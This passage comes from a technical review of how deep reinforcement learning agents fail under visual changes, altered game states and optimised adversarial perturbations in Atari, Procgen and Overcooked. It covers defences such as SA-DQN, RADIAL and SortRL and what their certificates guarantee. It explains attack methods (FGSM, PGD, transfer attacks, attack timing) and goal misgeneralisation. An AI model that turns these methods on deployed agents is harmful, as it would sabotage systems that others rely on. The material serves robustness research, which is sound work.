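
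$$G_2(G_1(t))\approx t,\qquad G_1(G_2(s))\approx s$$

where $t$ is an altered frame and $s$ an original one. During play, each altered frame went through $G_1$ and the old policy acted on the output. The policy's weights stayed exactly as they were.

The agent kept its skill at the original game, because nobody had changed its weights. But the altered game might have required something the policy lacked, or the added shapes might have hidden something any player needs. The translator could not have supplied a missing skill, because it learned only from images collected by an agent that could not play, and it was never trained on where the paddle should go. It also had only the altered frames to work from, so these must still have contained enough information to play well. This matters most for the green lines, which hid parts of the ball in some frames.

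The scores with translation are probably slightly too high, because Gamrian and Goldberg chose among versions of the translator by how many points the agent scored with each, which favours versions that scored well by chance. But this selection cannot produce 300 points from a policy that is unable to play. The 362 points with the rectangle also do not show an improvement over the original 302, since both figures may vary from game to game.

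Some of the translated frames lacked the ball, and others had missing or smudged bricks. The agent still scored 300 or more, though a person might well find a missing ball more disturbing than an extra rectangle. The agent may have relied on its memory when a frame lacked the ball, and the exact state of the brick wall may rarely affect where the paddle should go.

Gamrian and Goldberg also tried a harder case, the car-racing game Road Fighter. They trained an agent to score over 10,000 points on the first level, but it scored 0 on each of the other three. With the images from those levels translated into the style of the first, it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The later levels have different road widths and sharper bends as well as new backgrounds, so the shift is not purely visual, and translation could not be expected to recover the full score. Some of the remaining loss came from the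 translator, which turned the colourful bonus cars red, like the cars the agent had learned to avoid. The agent therefore avoided them and missed 1,000 points each time.

### A filled line in Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found a similar collapse in Amidar, a game somewhat like Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines, earns reward the first time it visits each line segment and must avoid five enemies. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game so they could set its internal variables directly. When they started a trained agent on a board with one segment already filled in, its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

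On the screen, this looks much like one of the changes to Breakout, but it changes the game's state and not the renderer, which draws a filled segment as it always does. That segment no longer yields any reward, and the level is one segment closer to completion. Witty and colleagues make this point when they contrast their changes with adversarial attacks, which alter only what the agent perceives.

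A failure can mean different things depending on whether the change is purely visual or alters the game's state. A purely visual change leaves the right action in each state the same, so an agent that played well in training has already learned what to do. A change of state may put the agent in a situation that could never have come up in training, where even perfect perception would not guarantee a good decision. With one of 88 segments filled, though, a good player would hardly need a new plan.

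Witty and colleagues also tested other changes of state. They filled one to four segments, added a segment, removed enemies, shifted an enemy along its path, or started the player somewhere else. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting positions. It mostly stood still and often ended the game without completing a segment. It also overestimated the reward it would collect, though in ordinary play its estimates had only small errors in both directions.

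The researchers trained a new agent on each type of change to check that the altered boards were playable. These agents earned 77 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward with filled segments, 90 per cent with new starting positions, 94 per cent with an added segment and 74 per cent with a shifted enemy, so those changes did not make the game much harder. However, the new agent earned only 14 per cent with enemies removed, so a poor score by the ordinary agent there is hard to interpret.

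The ordinary game in this study was deterministic. Every episode started from the same position and the enemies moved on a fixed schedule, so an agent could score well by memorising a route. Starting each training episode with fifty random actions almost doubled the reward under all the changed conditions. The agent was still far from robust in most of them, but the improvement suggests that at least part of the brittleness came from the narrow training rather than the algorithm.

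### HackAtari: changes of colour and small shifts

The Amidar and Breakout studies each focus on one or two games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to test many more by overwriting the Atari emulator's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black without changing how the cars move. Other cells control speeds and positions, so the same method can also change the gameplay.

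Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this tool to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. They compared six algorithms that learn from pixels. DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN estimate the value of each action and usually take the best one, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen. All the agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames. Each score is the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) from 30 test episodes.

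Their overall results combine colour changes with changes to the games' rules and layout, but the appendix lists every variation separately. The table below contains the clear colour changes and a shift of the shields in Space Invaders. Each entry gives the scores before and after the change, in that order. C51 is missing because it has no results for River Raid or Space Invaders.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
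|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |
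| Space Invaders: shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 3,225 → 3,853 | 6,183 → 2,863 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 |

Changes of colour alone can therefore destroy an agent's performance. In Boxing, agents that had been close to a knockout score of 100 ended up roughly level with their opponent, as a random player does. In River Raid, every agent in the table scored less than the 1,476 points that random actions earn. These policies responded to the new colours with reliably bad actions, whereas a policy that simply could not interpret the new picture might act more or less at random.

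The size of a visual change does not predict how much score an agent loses. The bricks in Breakout cover far more of the screen than the ball and paddle, yet turning them all red made little difference to most agents. Turning the ball and paddle red reduced every agent's score by at least three quarters. A player has to follow the ball and paddle, so a policy is more likely to depend on how they look. Losses in Freeway fell between these two results, moderate for most agents and heavy for DQN.

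In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel clearly hurt only DQN. It had no clear effect on PPO, IMPALA or i-DQN, and although M-DQN's average fell by more than half, its confidence intervals before and after the shift overlap. A shift of three pixels seriously harmed DQN, i-DQN and M-DQN, while the intervals for PPO and IMPALA still overlap. Moving the shields also changes the game itself, because they block shots and a shot near the edge may now get past. But three pixels can hardly make the game much harder, and PPO and IMPALA played almost as well as before.

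This comparison cannot establish whether methods that learn action values are more fragile than methods that learn action probabilities, because the agents came from different research groups and differed in other ways too. IMPALA, for example, used a larger network. Blüml and colleagues describe the standard small network for PPO in the main text but an IMPALA-style one in the appendix, so PPO's relative stability in Space Invaders could also be due to its network.

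### Changes to gameplay

Most of the other variations alter what happens in the game. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her, and one variation removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts. A variation of Seaquest removes the enemies, and one of Frostbite stops the ice floes from moving. Blüml and colleagues call these changes simplifications, and they usually do make the games easier for a person. But in Kangaroo, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 and IMPALA's from 6,244 to 0.

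A game that is simpler for a person can still be harder for an agent to score in. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents directly on Kangaroo without dangers for ten million frames, and those agents also scored 0. So did agents trained on Donkey Kong without its barrels. With no enemies to fight, an agent gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal, and random exploration may never get that far. A zero in this version of Kangaroo is therefore poor evidence that an agent failed to recognise a familiar game. Freeway with black cars, however, was just as learnable as the original. An agent trained with black cars scored 32.7, while an agent trained on the original game scored 31.4 on the original and 24.6 with black cars.

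The most quoted comparison in the 2025 study concerns 15 games with one variation each. Blüml and colleagues report that even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents overall, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. They measure this as

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|}$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the agent's scores before and after the change, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of a random player in the same two versions.

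The formula gives ten games when applied to the published scores, but only if Bowling is included. IMPALA's actual score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62, but the random player's rose more, from 63 to 90, so the formula records a loss of 57 per cent. That loss is hard to interpret because random play beats the trained agent in both versions. The other nine losses are large and clear, but only those in Boxing and Breakout come from a simple change of colour. The Amidar variation changes the player's character, and the other six change the gameplay.

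Blüml and colleagues also used the agents' failures to help choose the 15 variations, as in the pilot sweep in the platform game. They chose variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do as well as before or better. The result of ten out of 15 is therefore weak evidence of how often an arbitrary change would break an agent.

### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play the same 15 pairs of games. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. The main text gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the final data cover 128 of them, an average of between eight and nine per game.

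People did better on the variation in 13 of the games, often by a wide margin. In Kangaroo without dangers their average score rose from 460 to 2,431, and in Freeway with stationary cars it rose from 18 to 36. They did slightly worse in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze. Even there, they lost much less than the agents did.

Part of the improvement must come from practice, because everybody played the variation last. The participants also had information that the agents lacked, such as being told in the Freeway instructions that all the cars had stopped. These advantages matter little if the aim is only to show that the altered games are playable, but they matter more if the aim is to compare how well people and agents adapt without warning.

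For changes of colour, the human evidence is weaker than the overall result suggests. In Boxing, people scored −2.75 on the original and −0.93 with a red player, while random play scored about 1 in both. These people had not yet learned the game, so they had no skill to lose. In Breakout, their score rose from 8 to 10, well above a random player's single point but far below the hundreds that most of the agents scored. A change might disrupt an expert's timing without affecting a beginner, and this study tested no experts. The evidence is stronger for the shields in Space Invaders, where people improved from 238 to 287 after the shift of three pixels. Delfosse and colleagues also found that people's average rose from 21.7 to 29.3 in Freeway with black cars, though they required only three players per game.

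### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good indication of the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents that learned to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of on the ball. In a variation called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent has hit it back. The ball moves as before, but during that time the opponent's paddle no longer tracks it. In the 2025 tests, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 and i-DQN's from 19 to −18, close to the worst possible score of −21. PPO agents trained on the variation itself scored 18.1, so the game was still playable.

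An obvious way to look for such a problem is a saliency map. For these agents, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, just as one would hope for an agent that follows the ball. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let $b$ be the height of the ball and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose that the agent moves its own paddle to

$$y=0.2\,b+0.8\,e$$

In ordinary play $e$ is close to $b$, so $y$ is too, and the agent returns the ball. A saliency map highlights the ball, because moving the ball does change $y$. But if the opponent freezes at height 20 and the ball arrives at height 70, the agent goes to $14+16=30$ and misses by 40. The map correctly shows which objects matter but not how the network combines them, which determines whether the agent can return the ball when the opponent's position no longer tracks it.

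Breaking the link between the two heights is a better test, but a lower score alone doesn't prove that the agent used the opponent's paddle as a guide. The agent could also fail because a paddle that suddenly freezes is unfamiliar. One could settle the question by recording whether the agent moves its own paddle to the height that the frozen paddle would indicate. Agents also differ in how strongly they show this weakness. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, within the margin of error.

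### Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

Delfosse and colleagues group the Pong case with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Their other example is the platform game CoinRun, where the agent should collect a coin. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level learned to run to the end instead. If the coin is moved, such an agent still jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies, but reaches the end without collecting the coin.

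The failures in Breakout and Amidar are both losses of competence under the new conditions, not the successful pursuit of a different goal. The Breakout agent missed the ball and scored 0, which achieves no plausible alternative goal. The added rectangle left the agent unable to apply its skill to the picture, and the translator restored that ability. The Amidar agent stood still until an enemy caught it, which serves no recognisable goal either.

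An agent can score zero through either type of failure, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. In Kangaroo, according to Blüml and colleagues, agents prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the joey. Without monkeys, an agent that is still good at fighting them scores nothing, and so does an agent that the change has confused. Only the agent's behaviour could show which type of failure occurred. Pong lies somewhere between the two types. Its scores fit both an agent that competently keeps level with its opponent, which is the wrong goal, and one that tries to return the ball but is misled about where it is. Either way, the remedy would have to break the agent's dependence on the opponent, whereas the Breakout agent had to learn to ignore a rectangle.

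The difference also matters for safety in use, because an agent that has lost its competence is likely to fail visibly and early, while one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may make a lot of progress towards it before anyone notices.

### The objection that any unfamiliar input would cause failure

A sceptic might say that these results are unsurprising, because a neural network learns from examples and nobody should expect it to behave sensibly on images unlike any of them. On this view, the experiments only confirm that the test images were new.

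The objection is false in its simple form, because some unfamiliar pictures are harmless even in a game where others ruin an agent's play. No agent had seen Breakout with all its bricks red, yet PPO scored 413 on it. IMPALA did as well as before in StarGunner, a shooting game, with the mountains removed. The agent that was given the translator's smudged frames also played well, though they were unlike real Breakout frames.

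A more careful objection is that the altered games were unfair because they had become harder or had lost information that a player needs. People with less than half an hour of practice coped with most of the variations, which answers the concern about difficulty for those variations. The human comparison is weaker evidence against lost information, because the participants played in colour, while agents of this type usually receive greyscale frames. Two colours that a person easily tells apart can turn into nearly the same grey, so a red boxer might be hard to make out in the agent's version of the picture. Training a new agent on the recoloured game would settle the matter, as it did for Freeway, but there is no such check for Boxing. The translation experiment settles it for the four versions of Breakout, because the old policy scored at least 300 with no information beyond the altered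 frames.

Neither control explains why the agents failed when people did not. People come to a new game after years of seeing objects in different colours and against different backgrounds, whereas almost all of these agents had trained on a single game with a single appearance. A person with equally narrow experience might also fail when the picture changed. The Atari agents in the 2025 study had some variety in training, because the emulator randomly repeated a quarter of their actions. This varied the course of play but not the colours.

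The failures could therefore come from reinforcement learning itself, from the type of network, or from training data in which colours and backgrounds never varied. Separating these explanations requires training agents on many appearances and then testing them on new ones. The closest test here is the random starts in Amidar, which varied the agent's situation but not the game's appearance.

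## Experiments that optimise the change against the agent

A tester who uses a network's weights can break an agent with much smaller changes than turning the player in Boxing red, which was chosen without consulting any weights. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the range from black to white, which is one grey level on an ordinary screen. A standard agent went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21.

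### What the attacker knows and controls

Most of these studies assume an attacker who can alter every rendered image, within a limit $\varepsilon$, before it reaches the network. The attacker cannot change the game, the rewards or the network's weights, and acts only after training ends.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of the agent's network, while in a black-box attack the attacker has to work with a substitute. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of the black-box attack. In the first, the attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not its random starting weights. In the second, the attacker did not know the algorithm or its settings either. In both versions the attacker had access to the game, and so could train a separate agent on it, compute changes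 that fooled that agent and use them against the target. This works only to the extent that separately trained networks share weaknesses.

Even the black-box attacker has to alter the agent's input while the agent plays, which few real attackers could do. This limitation matters less if the aim is to find out how badly an agent can fail, since the attacker is then just a way to search for harmful changes.

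### From a gradient to a changed action

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which researchers had developed for image classifiers. The attacker runs the network on the current frame and notes its preferred action. A loss $J$ measures how far the network is from complete confidence in that action. The attacker then computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels $x$, much as training computes a gradient with respect to the weights, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

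$$\hat{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

For a linear score, this is exactly the worst permitted change, and on a single 84-by-84 frame it can be up to 84 times as effective as random noise of the same size per pixel. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the pixels change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in later work, so takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

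A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the values into probabilities to compute the attack, while the agent still took the action with the highest value.

This loss is designed to change the agent's action rather than to lower its score directly, on the assumption that a trained agent's preferred action is a good one.

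Huang and colleagues also tested a limit on the total change across all pixels, rather than on the change to each pixel. Their agents received four stacked frames, or 28,224 values, so $\varepsilon=0.001$ allowed a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one example from Pong, the most effective change within this limit was to add a fake ball below the real one. A person could see this change and might also hesitate between the two balls.

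### The first attacks on Atari agents

The 2017 experiments are now mainly of historical interest because later attacks are stronger. Huang and colleagues trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C and TRPO, another algorithm that adjusts action probabilities. They trained five networks for each combination of game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten episodes. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. This is about a quarter of a grey level, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the attack. The finding therefore concerns the network's sensitivity more than changes that could appear on a screen.

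DQN was the most vulnerable of the three algorithms. Attacks computed on a substitute agent did less damage than white-box attacks, and even less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered scores substantially in most games.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, asked how often an attacker needs to act. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong from 42 by 42 pixel greyscale images, again with $\varepsilon=0.001$. Altering only every tenth frame did little harm. But computing a change on every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new change for every frame, so the same change is evidently effective across a run of similar frames.

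Kos and Song also tried attacking only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, which in Pong tends to happen shortly before it wins a point. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode, against 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, but did far more damage, as one would expect in a game with a few critical decisions. The evidence that timing matters comes from a single game, though, and they present it as preliminary.

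### The worst step and the worst episode

An agent's errors affect later steps, so the change that does the most damage at one step may not do the most damage over the whole episode. An image classifier makes only one decision per image, so the most damaging change is whichever one causes the error.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. One route is worth 100 points but runs along a ledge, where a single wrong step ends the episode with nothing. The other is a safe detour worth 90. An attacker that pushes the agent towards whichever action it values least sends it on the detour, so the agent loses 10 points. An attacker that waits until the agent is on the ledge makes it lose all 100. The first attacker does less damage because it relies on the agent's own value estimates, which don't account for later interference.

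Zhang and colleagues formalise this in their state-adversarial decision process. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the lowest value that an attacker can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here $\hat s$ is the false observation, $B(s)$ is the set of permitted ones, $p$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. Because $\tilde V$ also appears on the right, the attacker takes later attacks into account.

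This is the equation of an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker acts by choosing what to show the agent and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A strongest attacker therefore exists and can be deterministic. In a small problem, one can find it by starting from any guess for $\tilde V$ and applying the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder, and one may not exist. In the three-state example where random play beats the ordinary best policy, random play is worth 50 from every state. A policy that always takes the first action is worth 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy that uses only the current observation matches or beats both from every state. Which policy is most robust therefore depends on how much each starting state counts.

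With images, the attacker has thousands of pixel values to choose at every step, so solving the equation exactly is infeasible. An alternative is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the attacker against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed attacker. According to Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, this method greatly improves robustness on continuous control tasks but requires extra computation and experience. Agents in such tasks usually receive a short list of positions and speeds, not an image.

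An agent can look robust simply because the attack was weak. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO to control a simulated humanoid from a list of 376 numbers and scored it under several attacks with the same limit. Its average reward was 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 under an older attack guided by the value estimates from the agent's training. Under their strongest attack, which combined two new methods, the average fell to 884.

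### SA-DQN: a penalty for decisions that could change

The obvious defence is to attack the agent during training. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent this way, and it then resisted the one-step attack, even at sizes not used in retraining. Zhang and colleagues got much worse results with DQN and ten-step PGD. After training with half the frames under attack, their agent scored only 10 in Pong without an attack and still lost 0–21 with one. In RoadRunner, its score fell from 22,944 to 14 under attack. The two studies used different algorithms as well as different attacks, so the stronger attack may not fully explain the worse results.

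Their alternative, SA-DQN, penalises the network directly wherever a permitted change could alter its decision. They justify it with a bound on how much reward the strongest attacker can take away:

$$\text{loss}\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\;\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute terms and $D_{TV}$ measures how far the action probabilities move, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ in total. A DQN agent takes one action with certainty, so $D_{TV}$ is always 0 or 1, and the bound is informative only if no decision can change in any state. It gives a reason to keep decisions stable, but it says nothing useful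 about an agent that mostly does so.

For each image in a training batch, SA-DQN adds the penalty

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

where $Q$ is the network's estimate of an action's value and $a^*$ is its preferred action on the clean image. The inner part finds the altered image on which a rival action comes closest to $a^*$, or overtakes it by most. The penalty stops falling once every rival trails by at least $c$. Zhang and colleagues either search for that image with PGD, which may miss the worst case, or compute an upper limit on the difference with a method called convex relaxation. In BankHeist, the convex version scored 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 under one, and the PGD version 1,245 and 1,006.

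### RADIAL: keeping the intervals apart

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a kind of upper limit that takes less computation. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take under attack and carries these ranges through the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, every action has a lower and an upper limit on its value. If the lower limit of the preferred action exceeds the upper limits of all the others, no permitted change can alter the decision.

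Their method, RADIAL, trains on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty for overlapping ranges. For DQN, the penalty from each rival action $y$ is

$$Q_{\text{diff}}\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline{Q}(y)-\underline{Q}(a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}\big)$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is its lead over $y$ on the clean image (or zero if it has none), and the bars mark upper and lower limits. Suppose that $a$ has value 10 and a lower limit of 8. A rival with value 9.8 and an upper limit of 11 adds a penalty of 0.62. Another with value 4 and an upper limit of 9 overlaps less but adds 24, because switching to it would be a serious mistake. SA-DQN has no such weighting and penalises a switch between two nearly equal actions just as readily.

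RADIAL was also faster. Including standard training, it took 17 hours on hardware where SA-DQN took 35.

### SortRL: a network that cannot react strongly

Nie and colleagues change the network instead of the loss. In their method, SortRL, no output can change by more than the largest change to any single pixel. Each unit adds constants to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum. The first three steps cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of inputs, and neither can the sum, because its weights are positive and add up to at most 1.

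If each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the score of the best action therefore falls by at most $\varepsilon$ and the score of the runner-up rises by at most $\varepsilon$. So the action is guaranteed not to change if the two scores are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. For example, if the scores are 0.50 and 0.45, no change below 0.025 per pixel, or about 6/255, can alter the action.

This network is hard to train by reinforcement learning because its layers need re-centring around averages that drift as the agent's behaviour changes. Nie and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary DQN agent as a teacher, recorded 100,000 of its states and actions in each Atari game, and trained the new network to imitate the teacher. Where the network already agreed with the teacher, a second term in the loss widened the best action's lead over the others.

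### Scores under attack

All the agents in the table act from images. The attack runs ten steps of PGD on every frame. The last column gives the share of decisions that provably cannot change under any attack that alters each pixel by at most 1/255. Nie and colleagues compiled these scores, and those for the first three agents in each game match the results of tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 5/255 | Certified decisions (%) |
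|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −20.9 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 100 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.49 |
| | SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.82 |
| | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 99.94 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 97.63 |
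| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 98.17 |
| | SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,318 | 99.69 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60.20 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.42 |
| | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 | 99.98 |

At 1/255, the limit used to train SA-DQN and RADIAL, all three defences work almost perfectly against this attack and reduce performance only slightly in ordinary play. Zhang and colleagues also attacked SA-DQN with 50 steps of PGD, which did not reduce its performance further. Beyond the training limit, the protection can vanish. In Pong, SA-DQN is unbeaten at 1/255 but loses nearly every point at 5/255.

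SortRL holds up best at 5/255. Nie and colleagues also tested it in Freeway at 20/255 with stronger attacks. It scored 27.2, while the best earlier method, which trains RADIAL on a curriculum of attacks, scored 21.2.

Agents that resisted attacks still did much worse on new levels. Both teams also used Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, and trained agents from images on only some of the levels. In the Procgen game Jumper, SortRL scored 9.1 on familiar levels and about 4.7 on unseen levels at every attack size up to 5/255. Without an attack, standard PPO scored 8.7 on familiar levels and 4.2 on unseen ones. The unseen levels have different layouts, so this is not a purely visual test.

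### What a certificate guarantees

The certified share is the proportion of frames met during testing for which there is a proof that no change within the limit alters the agent's action. If every frame of an episode is certified, an attacker restricted to such changes cannot alter the episode or its score. Zhang and colleagues obtained this for Pong.

A certified share just below 100 per cent guarantees much less than a share of 100 per cent. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, SA-DQN's 97.63 per cent in BankHeist would leave about 24 uncertified. An attacker who succeeds at one of them may lead the agent into states that the tester never examined, where the certified share is unknown. A certificate also does not mean that the action is good, since the policy that always holds down right and jump in the platform game would score 100 per cent.

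Oikarinen and colleagues designed another measure, greedy worst-case reward, to estimate the consequences of uncertified decisions. At each step, interval bounds identify the actions an attacker might cause. The tester makes the agent take the one its own network rates lowest, then continues the game. On this measure, SA-DQN scored 0 in RoadRunner at 1/255, although it scored 44,300 under PGD. RADIAL scored 45,770.

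That does not prove that an attacker could reduce SA-DQN's score to zero, because interval bounds overestimate what an attacker can do, especially in a network that was not trained with them. The measure is not a strict lower limit either, since the action that looks worst at one step may not be the worst for the episode, as at the fork in the road. The results show only that SA-DQN's true worst case in RoadRunner is no higher than about 44,300 and may be far lower.

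The same doubt applies to standard A3C agents. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, one with no defence kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points in RoadRunner under PGD at 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. They suggest that the resistance may come from its more random training and from network layers whose output is unaffected by many small changes. The attack may also have missed changes that would have lowered the score. Oikarinen and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who used better attacks to break 13 published defences for image classifiers. The Atari scores in the table come from an attack that works one frame at a time and is designed only to change the action, so an attacker trained to minimise the score over a whole episode might push them lower. The certificates would still hold, because they cover every attack within the limit.

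### Attacks on the starting position

An attacker may not need access to the agent's input. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025), the attacker rearranges a few objects before the episode begins. The test game is Overcooked, where one policy controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. The attacker may leave onions or dishes on empty counters or put onions in an empty pot, with a limit on the number of changes. The attacker chooses the changes by using the network's gradient to estimate how much each would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions.

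These attacks sharply reduced the rewards of standard agents. The objects are really in the kitchen, and the agent receives an encoded grid instead of an image, so the attacks are not visual shifts. They are closer to Amidar with a line already filled in. Wang and Liu likewise describe the failures as mostly a loss of ability, not the pursuit of a different goal.

Defences built around a limit on how much each pixel or input value can change do not address such changes. Training on the altered kitchens may also fail if an agent performs so badly that it earns no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore first use imitation to train the agent to behave in the altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original one, then return to reinforcement learning.

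### How likely a harmful image is without an attacker

A successful attack proves that the permitted set contains at least one harmful image, but not what share of the set is harmful. Even if each pixel of one 84-by-84 frame can only stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, there are $3^{7056}$ possible images, a number with more than 3,300 digits. If a billion of those images were harmful, random noise would still almost certainly never produce one.

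Kos and Song compared an optimised attack with random noise in Pong. The attack succeeded with changes of 0.001 per pixel, while random noise of up to 0.02, twenty times as large, did little harm. Noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage. However, they drew the noise from between zero and its maximum, so it also brightened the picture by 0.025 on average. The brightening may have caused some of that damage, since a network can be sensitive to brightness for reasons unrelated to attacks.

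A certificate holds regardless of how likely a change is, but only for changes within its limit. If a camera's errors never exceed one grey level, they cannot alter a decision certified at 1/255, however often they occur. A sideways shift of one pixel can change values at the edge of a white object by 255 times that limit. No certificate in the table covers such a shift, and Korkmaz has found that adversarially trained agents can remain sensitive to changes of this kind. Estimating how often an agent will fail in ordinary use requires a sample of the images it will meet, which an attack does not provide.

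## Experiments that put the same agents through both tests

Most of the experiments so far used only one kind of test. Gamrian and Goldberg drew rectangles on Breakout without attacking the agent, while Zhang and colleagues attacked agents but did not rotate the picture. To find out whether an agent that fails one test also fails the other, researchers have to run both on the same agent. Korkmaz has done this more than anyone else covered here, in the 2023 study that supplied the definition of fixed and optimised changes and in several related papers.

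### Five Atari games, one attack and six fixed changes

Korkmaz trained ordinary agents with double DQN, a common variant of DQN, on BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, River Raid and TimePilot. The optimised attack is the Carlini-Wagner method, which came from work on image classifiers. For each frame $s$, it looks for the nearest image $\hat s$ on which the agent prefers a different action:

$$\min_{\hat s}\lVert\hat s-s\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\arg\max_a Q(\hat s,a)\ne\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

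The six fixed changes need no access to the network. They are a change in brightness and contrast, a median blur, JPEG compression artefacts, a rotation of 1.4 to 5 degrees, a shift of one or two pixels, and a perspective tilt that moves the picture's corners by at most one to three pixels. Each entry below gives the normalised impact (the share of the score lost), followed by the perceptual distance from the original frame.

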